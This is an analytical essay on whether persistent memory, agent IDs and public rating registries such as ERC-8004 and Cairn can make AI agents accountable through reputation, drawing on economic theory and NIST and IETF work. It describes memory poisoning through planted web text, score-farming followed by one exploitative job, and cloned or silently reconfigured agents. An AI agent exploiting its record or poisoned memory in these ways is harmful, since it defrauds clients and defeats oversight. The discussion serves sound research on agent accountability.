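# Can persistent memory and identity make AI agents answer to their reputation?

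## How does reputation replace checking, and why does an ordinary AI model have none to lose?

Reputation is what others believe about an actor based on its past conduct. Economists study it mostly in markets such as car repair, medicine and legal advice, where buyers cannot judge the work before they pay and a lawsuit over a bad job may cost more than the job did. In those markets, a seller's interest in keeping its good name can replace inspection. The customer does not have to examine every repair if the garage stands to lose future customers over a bad one.

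AI agents raise the same difficulty. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. It consists of a model, usually a large language model, plus instructions, memory and the surrounding software. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can change it or switch it off. Suppose an agent processes 400 supplier invoices a day and its operator has time to check only 20 properly. The operator can pay for more checking, use a second AI system to check the invoices, though that system may also be unreliable, or find a reason to expect that the agent handles the other 380 as it handles the 20. With human contractors, reputation is often that reason. Whether it can be for AI agents too depends on what reputation does and what it requires to work.

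### Screening and discipline

A track record, meaning the stored history of what an actor did and how others judged it, has two uses that are easily confused. The first is screening, which means using a record to choose whom to trust. An operator who compares the error rates of two agents and hires the better one is screening, and the comparison helps even if neither agent would have behaved differently without a record. Similarly, crash-test scores steer buyers towards safer cars but have no effect on how a given car behaves in a crash. The second use is reputational discipline, in which an actor behaves well because misconduct would go on its record and lose it future benefits. Crash-test scores can discipline carmakers in this way, since poor scores reduce their sales.

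Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, makes nearly the same distinction. People may expect a party to do something because it would suffer later if it did not, or they may believe it to be something because of what they have seen so far. Cabral warns that economists call both "reputation", although the mechanisms are very different. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, a critique of reputation systems for AI agents, illustrate both with ride-hailing, where the platform removes drivers whose rating falls below a set score, and a low rating warns passengers off a driver.

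Data from eBay show that franker ratings can improve sellers' conduct without driving more bad sellers off the site. Until May 2008 an eBay seller could answer a buyer's bad rating with one of their own, and many buyers kept quiet for fear of it. eBay then barred sellers from rating buyers negatively. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 sellers through the change and measured their conduct with a separate set of anonymous star ratings that eBay had left unchanged. Buyers' satisfaction with the same sellers rose, while sellers left no faster than before. Klein and colleagues conclude that even the poor performers were better off improving than quitting. The sample leans towards large professional sellers, who have the most future trade to protect, so the effect may be weaker among casual ones.

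Screening helps an operator only to the extent that an agent keeps behaving as it has in the past. Discipline also helps when the agent could profit from changing its behaviour, for example once it handles larger sums.

### Where the incentive comes from

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked what would make a firm keep its promises if no court could enforce them. In their model, buyers discover quality only after purchase. A firm that sells the cheap version at the price of the good one makes a one-time gain, but every buyer learns that it cheated, and it can never again sell at the higher price. Klein and Leffler show that under perfect competition, losing those customers does not deter cheating. The price only just covers the cost of good work, so the lost sales would have brought no profit, and firms always cheat. To keep firms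 honest, the price must be high enough to give them a continuing stream of rents, which are earnings beyond what they could get by using their resources elsewhere, and the present value of those rents must exceed the gain from cheating.

Klein and Leffler find the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote that goldsmiths and jewellers earned high wages because customers entrusted them with precious metals. In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) worked out the price premium that stops sellers from cutting quality, and pointed out that it also repays them for what they spent on building a reputation.

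A different line of work starts from doubt about what kind of actor one is dealing with. *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982) defines a player's reputation as the beliefs that others hold about its unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that even a small doubt can have a large effect. Its example is a chain store that faces a potential competitor in one town after another. A price war against a newcomer costs the chain more than sharing the town would, but it might deter the next one. If everybody knows the chain's costs and the number of towns, the threat is empty. The chain will share the last town because there are no later competitors to deter. Fighting in the town before therefore deters nobody either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back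 to the first.

Now suppose the newcomers think there is a one-in-ten chance that this chain actually profits from price wars, and that a newcomer gains as much from sharing a town as it loses in a fight. In the equilibrium that Kreps and Wilson describe, every newcomer before the last three stays away, which means the first 97 in a series of 100 towns. They stay away because they know that even a chain that loses money on price wars would fight early newcomers to keep later ones unsure.

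The same mechanism works for honesty as for toughness. An opportunist with many jobs ahead does what an honest worker would do, which makes the two hard to tell apart. In the early towns either kind of chain would fight, so the newcomers learn nothing about which kind they face, and their estimate stays at one in ten. Where discipline is strong, then, a clean record is poor evidence of how the actor will behave once the discipline ends. In line with this, the economists Cabral and Hortaçsu, cited by Klein and colleagues, found that sellers get more negative feedback shortly before they leave eBay than they do on average over their time there.

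The two accounts also differ on what happens when the end is known. Rents alone deter misconduct only if there is no known last job, since otherwise the backward reasoning from the chain-store game applies to honest work too. Doubt about an actor's type can sustain good conduct until a few rounds before a known end. In both accounts, a longer future helps. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies a higher cost to build, the more occasions there are to use it and the more weight the actor gives to later profits.

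### When honesty pays

Suppose an actor in good standing earns a rent r in every period. Its discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next period relative to this one, and can account for the chance that the business ends for unrelated reasons. If the actor stays honest, its rents are worth r + dr + d²r + … = r/(1 − d). The future part, d·r/(1 − d), is the actor's continuation value, what it expects to gain from staying in business with its present record.

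Cheating once adds a gain g today. With probability p others find out, and the actor loses all later rents. With probability 1 − p nobody notices and business goes on as before. The expected loss is p times the continuation value, so honesty pays when

g ≤ p · d · r / (1 − d)

The threshold is the same for an actor that plans to cheat in every period until somebody notices.

Take r = 10 and d = 0.95. The continuation value is 9.5/0.05, or 190. If misconduct is always detected, no gain below 190, or nineteen periods' rent, is worth it. If it is detected one time in ten, the deterrent falls to 19. An operator who checks 20 invoices out of 400 has a p of 0.05 at best for any single invoice, so the deterrent is at most 9.5, less than one period's rent. Reputation increases the loss from failing a check, so an operator can manage with fewer checks but still needs some. How many fewer depends on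 the size of the rent and on how much an undetected lapse would bring in.

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980), the working version of the 1983 article, derives the same relation from prices. If buyers always notice bad work, the premium must equal the interest rate times the cost the seller would save by cutting quality. If they notice with probability p, the premium must be 1/p times as large. In the example above, deterring a gain of 190 at p = 0.1 requires a rent of 100 per period, where 10 was enough before.

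Delay weakens the deterrent by a comparable amount, because a seller can keep cheating until buyers find out. With the same rent and discount factor, Shapiro's formula gives a deterrent of about 12 per period of cheating when the lag is twelve periods, compared with 190 when buyers know by the next period. Flaws in much of what agents produce are slow to surface. For example, a security hole in a program may go unnoticed for a year.

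Customers can also punish honest sellers by mistake. Good products sometimes break, and Cabral notes that no seller would survive if customers left forever after the first breakdown. Customers do better to stay away for a limited time, but honest sellers still sometimes lose trust through bad luck, and they must be more patient to stay honest. In Cabral's model, if effort costs 60% of what a working product is worth, a discount factor (a measure of the seller's patience) above 0.6 is enough when good work never fails. It must exceed 0.75 when one good product in five fails anyway.

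The temptation to cheat also grows as the reputation does. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as capital that its owner can either keep for the income or cash in. A better record attracts bigger jobs, which raise both r and the sums a dishonest agent could take. Whether a long good record makes an actor safer then depends on which grows faster.

### What the calculation takes for granted

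Klein and Leffler explicitly assume that buyers can tell firms apart, that a firm that has cheated cannot reopen in the same industry under a new name, that all buyers hear of the cheating, and that managers care about wealth and do not value honesty for its own sake. These assumptions can be restated as four requirements for any actor.

Reputation can deter misbehavior only if the party that misbehaves is still there later to bear the loss. For an actor with no next period, d is effectively zero, so there is no deterrent, however large the rent.

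Reputation restrains an agent only if the agent can't easily start again. If a new name is free, the only penalty for misconduct is the trouble of starting over. Shapiro's model has an equilibrium only because new sellers must begin by charging the price of the lowest quality. If they could charge more, anyone could profit by selling rubbish for one period and leaving.

Reputation can replace checking only if others see the conduct, connect it with the right party and keep a record of it. Klein and Leffler observe that when buyers cannot tell whose product failed, the whole industry loses sales and the culprit bears only a small part of the loss.

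Finally, the prospect of loss has to affect what the party does. In Klein and Leffler's model, it affects managers who feel no shame, simply because they prefer more money to less.

Hu and colleagues list eight preconditions. Six of them fit under the four requirements above: persistent identity, repeated interaction, costly identity, observability, memory and sensitivity to sanctions. Another, that past behaviour predicts future behaviour, matters most for screening. The last is that onlookers learn from seeing others punished, which spreads discipline beyond the one who is caught. Hu and colleagues trace all eight to the fact that people have bodies, which persist, suffer and cannot be copied easily. That seems too strong, because much of the economics of reputation is about companies, which have no bodies. The people who run a company do have bodies, but the theory requires only that they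 care about money and have the power to decide. A body therefore seems to be one way of meeting the requirements rather than a further requirement.

### A model in separate sessions, and the company behind it

A language model's behaviour comes largely from its weights, the numbers its developer sets during training. In ordinary use, each session applies those weights to the text of that session and leaves them unchanged. The developer can run thousands of copies at once, and the fees go to the developer.

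If such a model processes the invoices without any added memory, a session that approves a false one ends with the day's batch, and the next morning's session starts from the same weights with no record of the mistake. The new session is in one sense the same party, since the same weights produce the same tendencies, so yesterday's errors are good evidence about today's work. That evidence is useful for screening. Discipline would require a consequence of the mistake to reach something that could have foreseen that consequence and acted differently. Nothing in this setup carries consequences from one session to the next, so the model escapes its past even without changing its name.

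Observation is also patchy, because each customer sees only its own sessions. Complaints attach to a product's name, which may belong to a company that built its service on somebody else's model. The model also has no rent to lose, so r is zero, and the deterrent is therefore zero even if every lapse is discovered and the future counts for almost as much as the present. Hu and colleagues make the related point that an agent with fixed weights, which does not learn from consequences during use, is not meaningfully deterred by damage to its reputation.

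Training may well make a model work carefully and honestly even when it has nothing at stake, just as some people would not pad an expense claim even if nobody could ever find out. Klein and Leffler exclude such honesty from their model by assumption. But an ordinary model has no reputation to lose, so an operator cannot rely on reputation to make it behave well on the 380 invoices that nobody opens.

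The developer, unlike the model, expects to be in business next year under a name that customers know. If it started again as a new company, it would have to win back customers, staff and computing capacity. Many people use its product and can report on it, and since all copies of the model share the same weights, a fault in one counts against the rest. It loses revenue when customers leave. It therefore meets the four requirements about as well as other large firms do, and it can act on the incentive by testing and retraining its models. If a model improves after a run of bad press, the developer, not the model, has responded to the loss, like the car maker after a poor crash test.

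This incentive has gaps, however. The developer's p is low exactly where customers cannot check the work, and people who are harmed but are not customers have no purchases to withdraw. The developer also shapes the product as a whole and does not choose what an agent does with a particular invoice. A model that did well on visible work and poorly on the rest could satisfy customers for a long time.

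The proposal is therefore to build the missing conditions into AI agents. An agent could have persistent memory, meaning information that is stored outside the model between sessions and read back into its input, so that it has access to its past. It could have an identifier that is hard to replace, such as a name, key or credential, by which others recognise it. Customers could write their judgements in a public record, and the agent could hold income or a deposit that it would forfeit for misconduct. Some of these parts already exist. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for registries of agents' identity, reputation and validation on the Ethereum blockchain.

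Gatta and colleagues leave open whether such arrangements can discipline an agent. They say it depends on how hard it is to get a new identity and how much an agent can take before it abandons the old one. Hu and colleagues think the approach is fundamentally mistaken. An agent's model, instructions, tools and memory can each change while its name stays the same, so the record under that name may not describe any single agent. They would rather constrain and monitor agents as they act. To restore discipline, the added memory, names and payments would have to meet all four requirements at once, in a system whose operator can replace any part of it overnight.

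## What has been built to give agents a lasting identity and a public record?

Developers have built memory systems, identity schemes and public registries separately, and an agent can have any one of these without the other two.

### How agent memory works

Suppose the invoice agent pays a supplier twice because the supplier reissued an invoice under a new number. When somebody notices, the software around the model can save a short note about the mistake in a database. When the supplier's next invoice arrives, the software searches the database, finds the note and adds it to the model's input along with the invoice. The model processes the note like any other text, and its weights don't change.

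*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) divides agent memory into three kinds. Episodic memory holds raw traces of what happened, such as the log of the double payment. Semantic memory holds conclusions drawn from those traces, for instance that this supplier often reissues invoices. Procedural memory holds routines, such as comparing amounts and dates before paying. Turning traces into conclusions and routines is called consolidation, and some commercial products have recently begun to do it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers it for its managed agents as "dreaming". Chard and colleagues consider OpenAI's ChatGPT memory and a feature from the company Letta closely related. They attribute much of the recent improvement in agents to memory that agents read and write during use.

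Changing a model's weights requires training and affects every agent that runs on them. A stored note affects only the agents that read it, starting with the next session. It has no effect if the search fails to find it, and no further effect once someone deletes it.

Search can often fail to find relevant records, especially records of failure. Chard and colleagues tested retrieval on a shared store of 933 ratings that agents had given to 218 tools and data sources. They matched the description of a task against the reasons raters gave on other occasions, then checked whether the search found the tool the agent had used. The right tool came first in 36% of cases and among the top five in 65%. For tools with mostly negative ratings, the top-five figure was 34%, compared with 72% for the rest, because reports of failure resemble task descriptions less closely than reports of success do. If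 the same is true of an agent's private notes, the agent is less likely to find notes on its failures than notes on its successes when it needs them.

A memory store is ordinary data, so anyone with write access can change it. The agent adds to it while working, and consolidation rewrites it. If a whole organisation shares the store, other agents write to it too. The operator can normally edit or delete any entry, or copy the entire store to a different agent. Outsiders may also get text into it by planting instructions on a web page from which the agent saves material.

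Memory solves one of the problems that the invoice example raises for reputational discipline. When the model handles today's invoice, its input can include a note about yesterday's mistake and the client lost because of it. But the operator decides whether to include the note, and clients normally can't see it.

### From agent IDs to attribution

Clients need a way to recognise the agent from outside. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's actions, for example as a header on its requests to a website. They wanted to support oversight by providing information about who uses agents, where and why. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" describing the underlying system, the particular agent, and the people and companies involved. If victims reported an agent for financial scams, a regulator could look up the card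 and ask the company running the agent to shut it down. Chan and colleagues also noted that a user might replace one agent with another that has the same inputs and memory, in which case investigators may have to combine the logs of two formally separate agents.

In a companion proposal, *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) attach the identifier to an instance, roughly one chat session with one user. They compare it to an aircraft's tail number, which people can use to look up both the history of that aircraft and information about all aircraft of its type. Their suggested ID has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance. The shared part should change if the developer replaces the model or a user fine-tunes it (trains it further on their own data). An ID can also list instructions and external memory as attributes, partly because either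 might contain text that manipulates the model.

An ID could also include past incidents, which would make it a track record. These incidents can concern a single instance, a user, or every instance of a system. The proposal recommends that companies start with an incident database for the whole system and add incidents for single instances once these stay active for longer. It also suggests that a user may hesitate to lend an ID to someone else, because the borrower could do lasting damage to the ID's reputation and the user would bear the loss.

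An ID of this kind has to withstand three attacks: altering it in transit, forging one in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine one to a different instance. Chan and colleagues think that existing encryption and digital signatures can deal with much of this. Neither can ensure that the information in an ID is true. As of April 2024, for instance, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the system. Users can also get rid of a history by copying the text of an old session into a new one, which breaks the link between the two IDs.

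*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these proposals. One of its three themes is attribution, which means linking actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. Since agents are not legal entities, the paper proposes "identity binding", in which someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent. That identity need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when there are legal grounds to do so, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. Certificates could add claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how closely people supervise it, and an agent ID would combine all of this information.

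The paper covers reputation only briefly. It leaves open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs or a system for reviewing agents. It also warns that a developer could favour its own agents by making its reputation system incompatible with others, much as a restaurant cannot move its Yelp profile to Google. In the later *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan expected private companies to provide reputation systems, because agents are more useful when they can tell trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. He saw no evidence yet of incompatible systems, but thought there was an incentive to build them.

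Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their 2025 proposals. An ID helps only if others recognise it, and an insecure design is hard to replace once many parties depend on it. Binding agents to people reduces anonymity, which can endanger whistleblowers. Knowing who is behind an agent does not settle who is liable for what it does. Certificates can also mislead people. The paper cites Edelman's 2009 evidence that websites with a privacy certificate from the company TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than websites without one. TRUSTe often did not check the privacy policies it certified, and an easily obtained seal is most useful to sites that could not otherwise earn trust.

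### Acting on a person's behalf

A bank that receives a payment order from the invoice agent may care less about the agent's history than about whether the company authorised the payment. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) show how to check this with an extension of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. People already use these protocols to log in to websites and to let, say, a calendar service read their airline bookings.

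In their scheme, the user logs in with an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs a delegation token. This digital document sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It refers to one document that identifies the user and another that identifies the agent and may describe the agent's abilities and limitations. A bank can check all three documents with the identity provider before it acts on the order.

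Limits on an agent's access can reduce the need to rely on its reputation. South and colleagues recommend writing these limits as rules that ordinary software enforces, because such rules hold even when someone tricks the model. If the token allows payments only to known suppliers and only up to €2,000, this lowers the most the agent could gain by misconduct, which is g in the earlier inequality. A smaller rent or less frequent checking is then enough to deter misconduct.

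The scheme has no ratings. A token can include an address where services log the agent's actions, but the token expires, so any lasting record would have to be tied to the agent's ID or the user's.

It is also hard to enter a bad outcome on the right party's record when agents delegate to other agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the available standards, points out that OAuth assumes that a person consents at the time and that authority is delegated only once. Without changes to the protocol, an agent either reuses its user's credentials, which makes the two indistinguishable, or receives a broad permanent key. If the invoice agent passes a task to a second agent, which passes part of it to a third, no production-ready standard lets every service in the chain trace the authority back to a person.

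### Names and certificates

The Agent Name Service is modeled on the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* by Huang, Narajala and colleagues (2025), gives each agent a structured name. One example is a2a://textProcessor.DocumentTranslation.AcmeCorp.v2.1.hipaa, which contains, in order, the communication protocol, the agent's name, its main capability, its provider, its version and an optional deployment note.

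To register, an agent submits its details and a request for a certificate. A registration authority checks the details and the legal entity behind the request. It then obtains a certificate that ties the name to a cryptographic key, and stores both in a directory. Anyone who looks up the name can check that the agent on the other end holds the matching key. Registrations expire unless the agent renews them, and the authority can revoke a certificate, for example if someone steals the key.

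The project has since become an open specification with a public steering committee. According to Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, the specifications are still drafts. Names now build on ordinary internet domains, as in ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, and a transparency log lets others verify registrations. By its own description, the project establishes identity and leaves applications to decide what an agent may do.

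This lets a record attach to something fairly durable, since a company that has used a domain for years would lose more than a registration fee by giving it up. The version number is a weaker guide because the provider declares it, and nothing in the certificate shows whether the model or memory behind version 1.0.0 has changed since last month.

### Standards work in late 2026

Official standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists research on agent security and identity as one of the initiative's three priorities. In a concept paper the same month, NIST asked companies and other interested parties whether an agent's identity should be persistent or tied to a specific task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper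 explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The choice matters for reputation because an identity that ends with the task cannot build up a record.

The paper drew more than 600 responses. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), written by three NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE, set out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have an identity separate from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should be involved when the stakes rise. The system should also record the agent's actions in a log that the agent cannot alter and that reveals any tampering. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully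 meet every principle, and it has not yet published its detailed practice guide.

Such a log would be valuable evidence for a track record because it covers actions that no client saw. But it doesn't contain a judgement of how well the agent did the work. A company that keeps the log for its own security also has no obvious reason to show it to competitors or future clients.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical protocols, is also still working out what an AI agent's identifier should refer to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports on its 127th meeting, in San Francisco. The working groups on OAuth and on software workload identity discussed how existing identifiers blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. A separate session covered tracing delegation and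 interactions between agents.

Flanagan is most concerned about privacy. Someone might ask an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If services can link the agent's requests to each other and to that person, they learn far more than they would from visits to airline websites. A public reputation needs similar links, because clients must be able to connect an agent's work for one party with its work for another. Detailed ratings could still identify the user, even if a scheme kept the user's name private and published only the ratings.

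### One agent's path through ERC-8004

Unlike these identity schemes, ERC-8004 gives clients a place to rate an agent's work. The draft on Ethereum's standards site, with examples from September 2025, describes separate registries for identities, feedback and the results of independent checks. All three run as programs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls.

Suppose the owner of the invoice agent wants to offer its services to other companies. The owner registers it in the identity registry and receives a token with a number, say 22. The token is the same type that people use to trade digital art. It points to a file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where clients can reach it. The owner can update the file, let someone else manage it, or transfer the token to a new owner. Because the registries store feedback under the number, a buyer of token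 22 also gets its record.

A first client hires the agent to check a month of invoices. Under the draft, the agent should sign an authorisation when it accepts the job, allowing this client to leave feedback until a certain date. The client can then post a score from 0 to 100, with optional tags and a link to a longer report. The report can include proof that the client paid, which makes a fake review somewhat more expensive. The client can later revoke the feedback, and anyone can add a response, for instance to show that the agent's owner gave a refund.

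The authorisation gives the agent's side some control over its own record, because a client who never receives one cannot post a score, however bad the work was. Careful clients could insist on the authorisation before they pay, but the agent's owner may still find it easy to keep less careful ones from posting. Some eBay sellers discouraged bad ratings by threatening to retaliate, which took more effort for a similar result.

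The owner can request an independent check for a more demanding client. The owner names a validator and supplies a job's inputs and outputs, and the validator returns a result between 0 and 100. The validator might rerun the job with its own money at stake, verify a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the output, or rely on secure hardware that reports which program ran. Under the draft, only the owner or a manager the owner appoints can make the request, so a good result for 20 batches of invoices shows little about the batches the owner did not submit.

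The standard does not handle payments, and the services that run the checks manage validators' rewards and any forfeited deposits. The feedback registry can compute an average score, but according to the draft, an average over all reviewers is open to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many reviewers. The draft leaves other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. The standard can prove that a description belongs to token 22, but not that the agent can do what the description promises or that it is harmless.

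### Ratings that fade

Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a record that agents themselves write and consult. An agent can look up the score of a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and can submit a rating between 0 and 1 afterwards. Software for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, automates the rating by having a small AI model judge each use of a tool.

The score depends on how much recent evidence there is. Cairn starts with two counts, a and b, both equal to 1. A rating s adds s to a and 1 − s to b, or less if the rater has only weak evidence. The average is m = a/(a + b). If n is the amount of evidence beyond the starting values, confidence is c = n/(n + 3), and the published score is

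c · m + (1 − c) · ½

An unrated agent scores 0.5 with zero confidence, and one rating of 0 lowers the score only to 0.458, so a single malicious reviewer can do little harm. Evidence loses half its weight every three days, because online services change and old ratings can mislead.

The fading also weakens discipline. An agent that receives ten ratings of 0 at once sees its score fall to about 0.18, but if nobody rates it again, the score returns to 0.48 after twelve days. Its confidence is then below the level at which Cairn recommends anything, so the agent looks much like a newcomer, even under its old name. Some forgetting is useful because honest sellers also fail at times, as in Cabral's model. Twelve days may be long enough to punish an unreliable data service, but it is a small penalty for an agent that has diverted a large payment.

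Most of the schemes establish who is acting or on whose behalf. ERC-8004 and Cairn also record how well the agent performs, and both attach their ratings to an identifier that can stay the same when the agent's configuration changes.

| Scheme | What the identifier refers to | Does it record conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| Instance IDs of Chan and colleagues | One session of a particular system, with a new system ID if the model changes | Optional links to past incidents |
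| Identity binding, from the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues | A legal person behind the agent | No |
| Delegation tokens of South and colleagues | A user's account and an agent registered with it | No ratings, but can link to activity logs |
| Agent Name Service | A domain and a cryptographic key, plus a version that the provider declares | No, its log covers registrations |
| NIST's principles, as summarised by Biometric Update | The agent itself, traceable to whoever launched it | A log of actions, without ratings |
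| ERC-8004 on Ethereum | A transferable token, controlled with a blockchain key | Yes, clients' scores and validators' results |
| Cairn, by Chard and colleagues | A text label that the rater supplies | Yes, ratings that fade within days |

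## Whose reputation is it when the model, memory and instructions can all be replaced?

If the owner of the invoice agent registers it as token 22 and later installs a different model, the agent keeps its number and ratings. Clients may then be reading ratings of a system that no longer runs. How much this matters depends on which part of the agent earned the ratings, and on who or what loses when the ratings fall.

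### Five things a record could be about

The narrowest possible owner of the reputation is a running instance, which is one process working through one conversation. It made the decisions that the client rates, but it has usually ended before the rating arrives, so the rating cannot affect it.

A memory store lasts longer and holds much of what makes one agent different from another, such as its notes on particular suppliers. But it does nothing by itself, and two models may act differently on the same note.

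An agent gets most of its abilities and habits from its model's weights, which stay fixed until someone updates them. But the same weights can run thousands of agents with different instructions, tools and owners. A client therefore can't tell from the weights' good record elsewhere whether this owner has set them up sensibly.

Developers also train a model to have a character, with a recognisable manner and certain values. This may be closest to what people mean by a person's reputation. Hu and colleagues doubt that this character is stable enough to support a reputation. They cite Deshpande and colleagues (2023), who found that giving a model a persona could make its output up to six times as toxic. They also cite Lu and colleagues (2025), who found that therapy-style and philosophical conversations made models drift from their trained character about seven times faster.

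The last candidate is the whole system. Hammond and colleagues (2025), whose description Hu and colleagues adopt, divide it into six parts: the weights, the software that directs the agent's steps, the memory, the instructions, the permissions to use tools, and the current context. Clients rate the joint result of all six, so the whole system best matches what a rating measures. Strictly speaking, though, changing any part makes it a different system.

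An operator can use a record without deciding which of these is really the agent. Screening may depend on one of them and discipline on another. For example, an agent's work might be reliable because of its weights, while only its owner stands to lose money.

### What 1,000 good ratings still predict

Suppose agent 22 has done 1,000 jobs, and clients rated every one good. If its configuration never changed and the next job is like the earlier ones, a client can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 of its jobs go wrong.

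Then the owner installs a new model and keeps the memory, instructions and tools. The old ratings still show that this owner once chose a good model and wrote workable instructions for it, but they are much weaker evidence about the new model's mistakes. Suppose a client thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model is unsuitable for the work and will botch one job in ten. That doubt alone adds a 1% risk of a botched job each time, over three times the earlier ceiling. Another 10,000 ratings of the old model would not reduce that risk, but a few ratings of the new one would. An unsuitable model would complete 30 jobs without a mistake only about 4% of the time. If a suitable model never fails, 30 good jobs in a row would reduce the client's doubt from 10% to about 0.5%.

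Next, the owner makes 50 copies of the updated agent and sends each client to whichever copy is free. At first, the ratings predict each copy's work as well as the original's, because all have the same configuration. This is an advantage over people, since clients can learn little about one accountant from a colleague's references. The copies then begin to behave differently as they save different notes. If a fraudulent supplier gets one copy to store a false bank account number, clients can't detect the problem from good ratings of the other 49.

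Copying can also increase how much there is to lose. In the earlier example, a continuation value of 190 and a 5% chance of detection deterred gains of up to 9.5. If 50 copies with the same prospects share one name and clients leave them all when one is caught, the business has 9,500 to lose, and the same 5% chance deters gains of up to 475. But this larger deterrent works only on a decision-maker who cares about the whole business, such as the owner. A copy that cared only about its own future work would still be deterred only from gains of up to 9.5.

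Finally, the owner sells the agent. In ERC-8004, the record moves with the token. If the buyer changes nothing, the ratings predict the agent's routine work as well as they did before the sale. But the buyer now chooses the model and the instructions, and the ratings contain no evidence about the buyer.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modeled such sales by assuming that a firm's only asset is its name and that clients cannot see when the name is sold. He found that there is always an active market for names, and no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good ones. If only good sellers bought good names, clients would pay high prices to any firm that had one, and bad sellers would then want to buy one too. The buyer of agent 22 might be a careful firm that wants to avoid a slow start, or one that plans to run a cheaper model under the old ratings.

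On a public blockchain, clients can see a token change hands. Hakenes and Peitz (2004) and Deb's *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (2012) both analyse markets where customers notice a new owner, and in both models customers keep trusting the name. In Hakenes and Peitz's model, customers expect the new owner to be good as well. In the equilibria Deb describes, competent firms can set themselves apart by what they buy. A visible sale therefore need not make a record worthless, provided the market attracts good buyers. Owners can also hide a sale, for instance by selling the company that holds the token.

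The chance to sell a record could give even a departing owner a reason to protect it. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), firms pass from one generation of owners to the next, and the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. That model deals with owners' hidden quality and does not cover whether they choose to cheat. Filipovich (2000) studied whether the option to sell a name reduces cheating towards the end of a relationship. In the economies he modelled, trade in names did not improve outcomes and could make them worse. So clients have little reason to assume that an owner who is about to sell will behave well.

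### Containers and configurations

Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation cannot work for agents built on language models. They compare their eight preconditions for reputation with four features of these agents. An agent has no fixed boundary, because its owner can swap any part. A line of instructions can change its character. Its memory sits outside the model, where other people can erase it or add to it. Dong and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, planted false memories in agents with a 98.2% success rate, using only ordinary queries. Finally, agents are easy to copy and replace.

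| Features of agents | Preconditions that they undermine | What clients or overseers can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceable parts and cheap copies | Persistent identity, costly identity | Tell which agent a record is about |
| Changeable character and replaceable parts | Past behaviour predicts future behaviour, repeated interaction with the same party, informative observation | Predict conduct from the record |
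| Detachable memory and cheap copies | Memory, sensitivity to sanctions, learning from the punishment of others | Correct conduct through the record |

When these preconditions fail, a high score can do harm because it leads clients to give the agent more important work. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that completes many trivial jobs within hours and then exploits the resulting score in one valuable job.

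Hu and colleagues distinguish an agent's container from its configuration. A wallet address, a web address or a registered name identifies the container, but the agent's behaviour depends on the configuration inside. An owner can switch to a worse model and keep the agent's good name. Someone else can clone a trusted agent, alter the clone, and benefit from its resemblance to the original. Hu and colleagues therefore reject the comparison of agent IDs with aircraft tail numbers. Airframes are physically stable, and modifying one requires a new certificate, whereas the parts of an agent can change without anyone outside noticing.

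The scheme proposed by Chan, Kolt and colleagues calls for a new system ID when the model changes. Its weakness is that it relies on somebody to report the change.

Hu and colleagues also draw on legal cases about people with dissociative identity disorder, who have two or more distinct identities and gaps in memory between them. Such a person has one credit score, under one name, even if different identities borrow and repay. Legal thinkers have proposed holding each identity responsible for its own acts, treating the identities as symptoms, or holding the person responsible as one body, and courts have not settled on an approach. The analogy fits punishment better than hiring, because a court must decide who deserves blame for a past act, while a client who needs invoices checked only has to estimate how well the next job will go.

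### Companies, people and learning models

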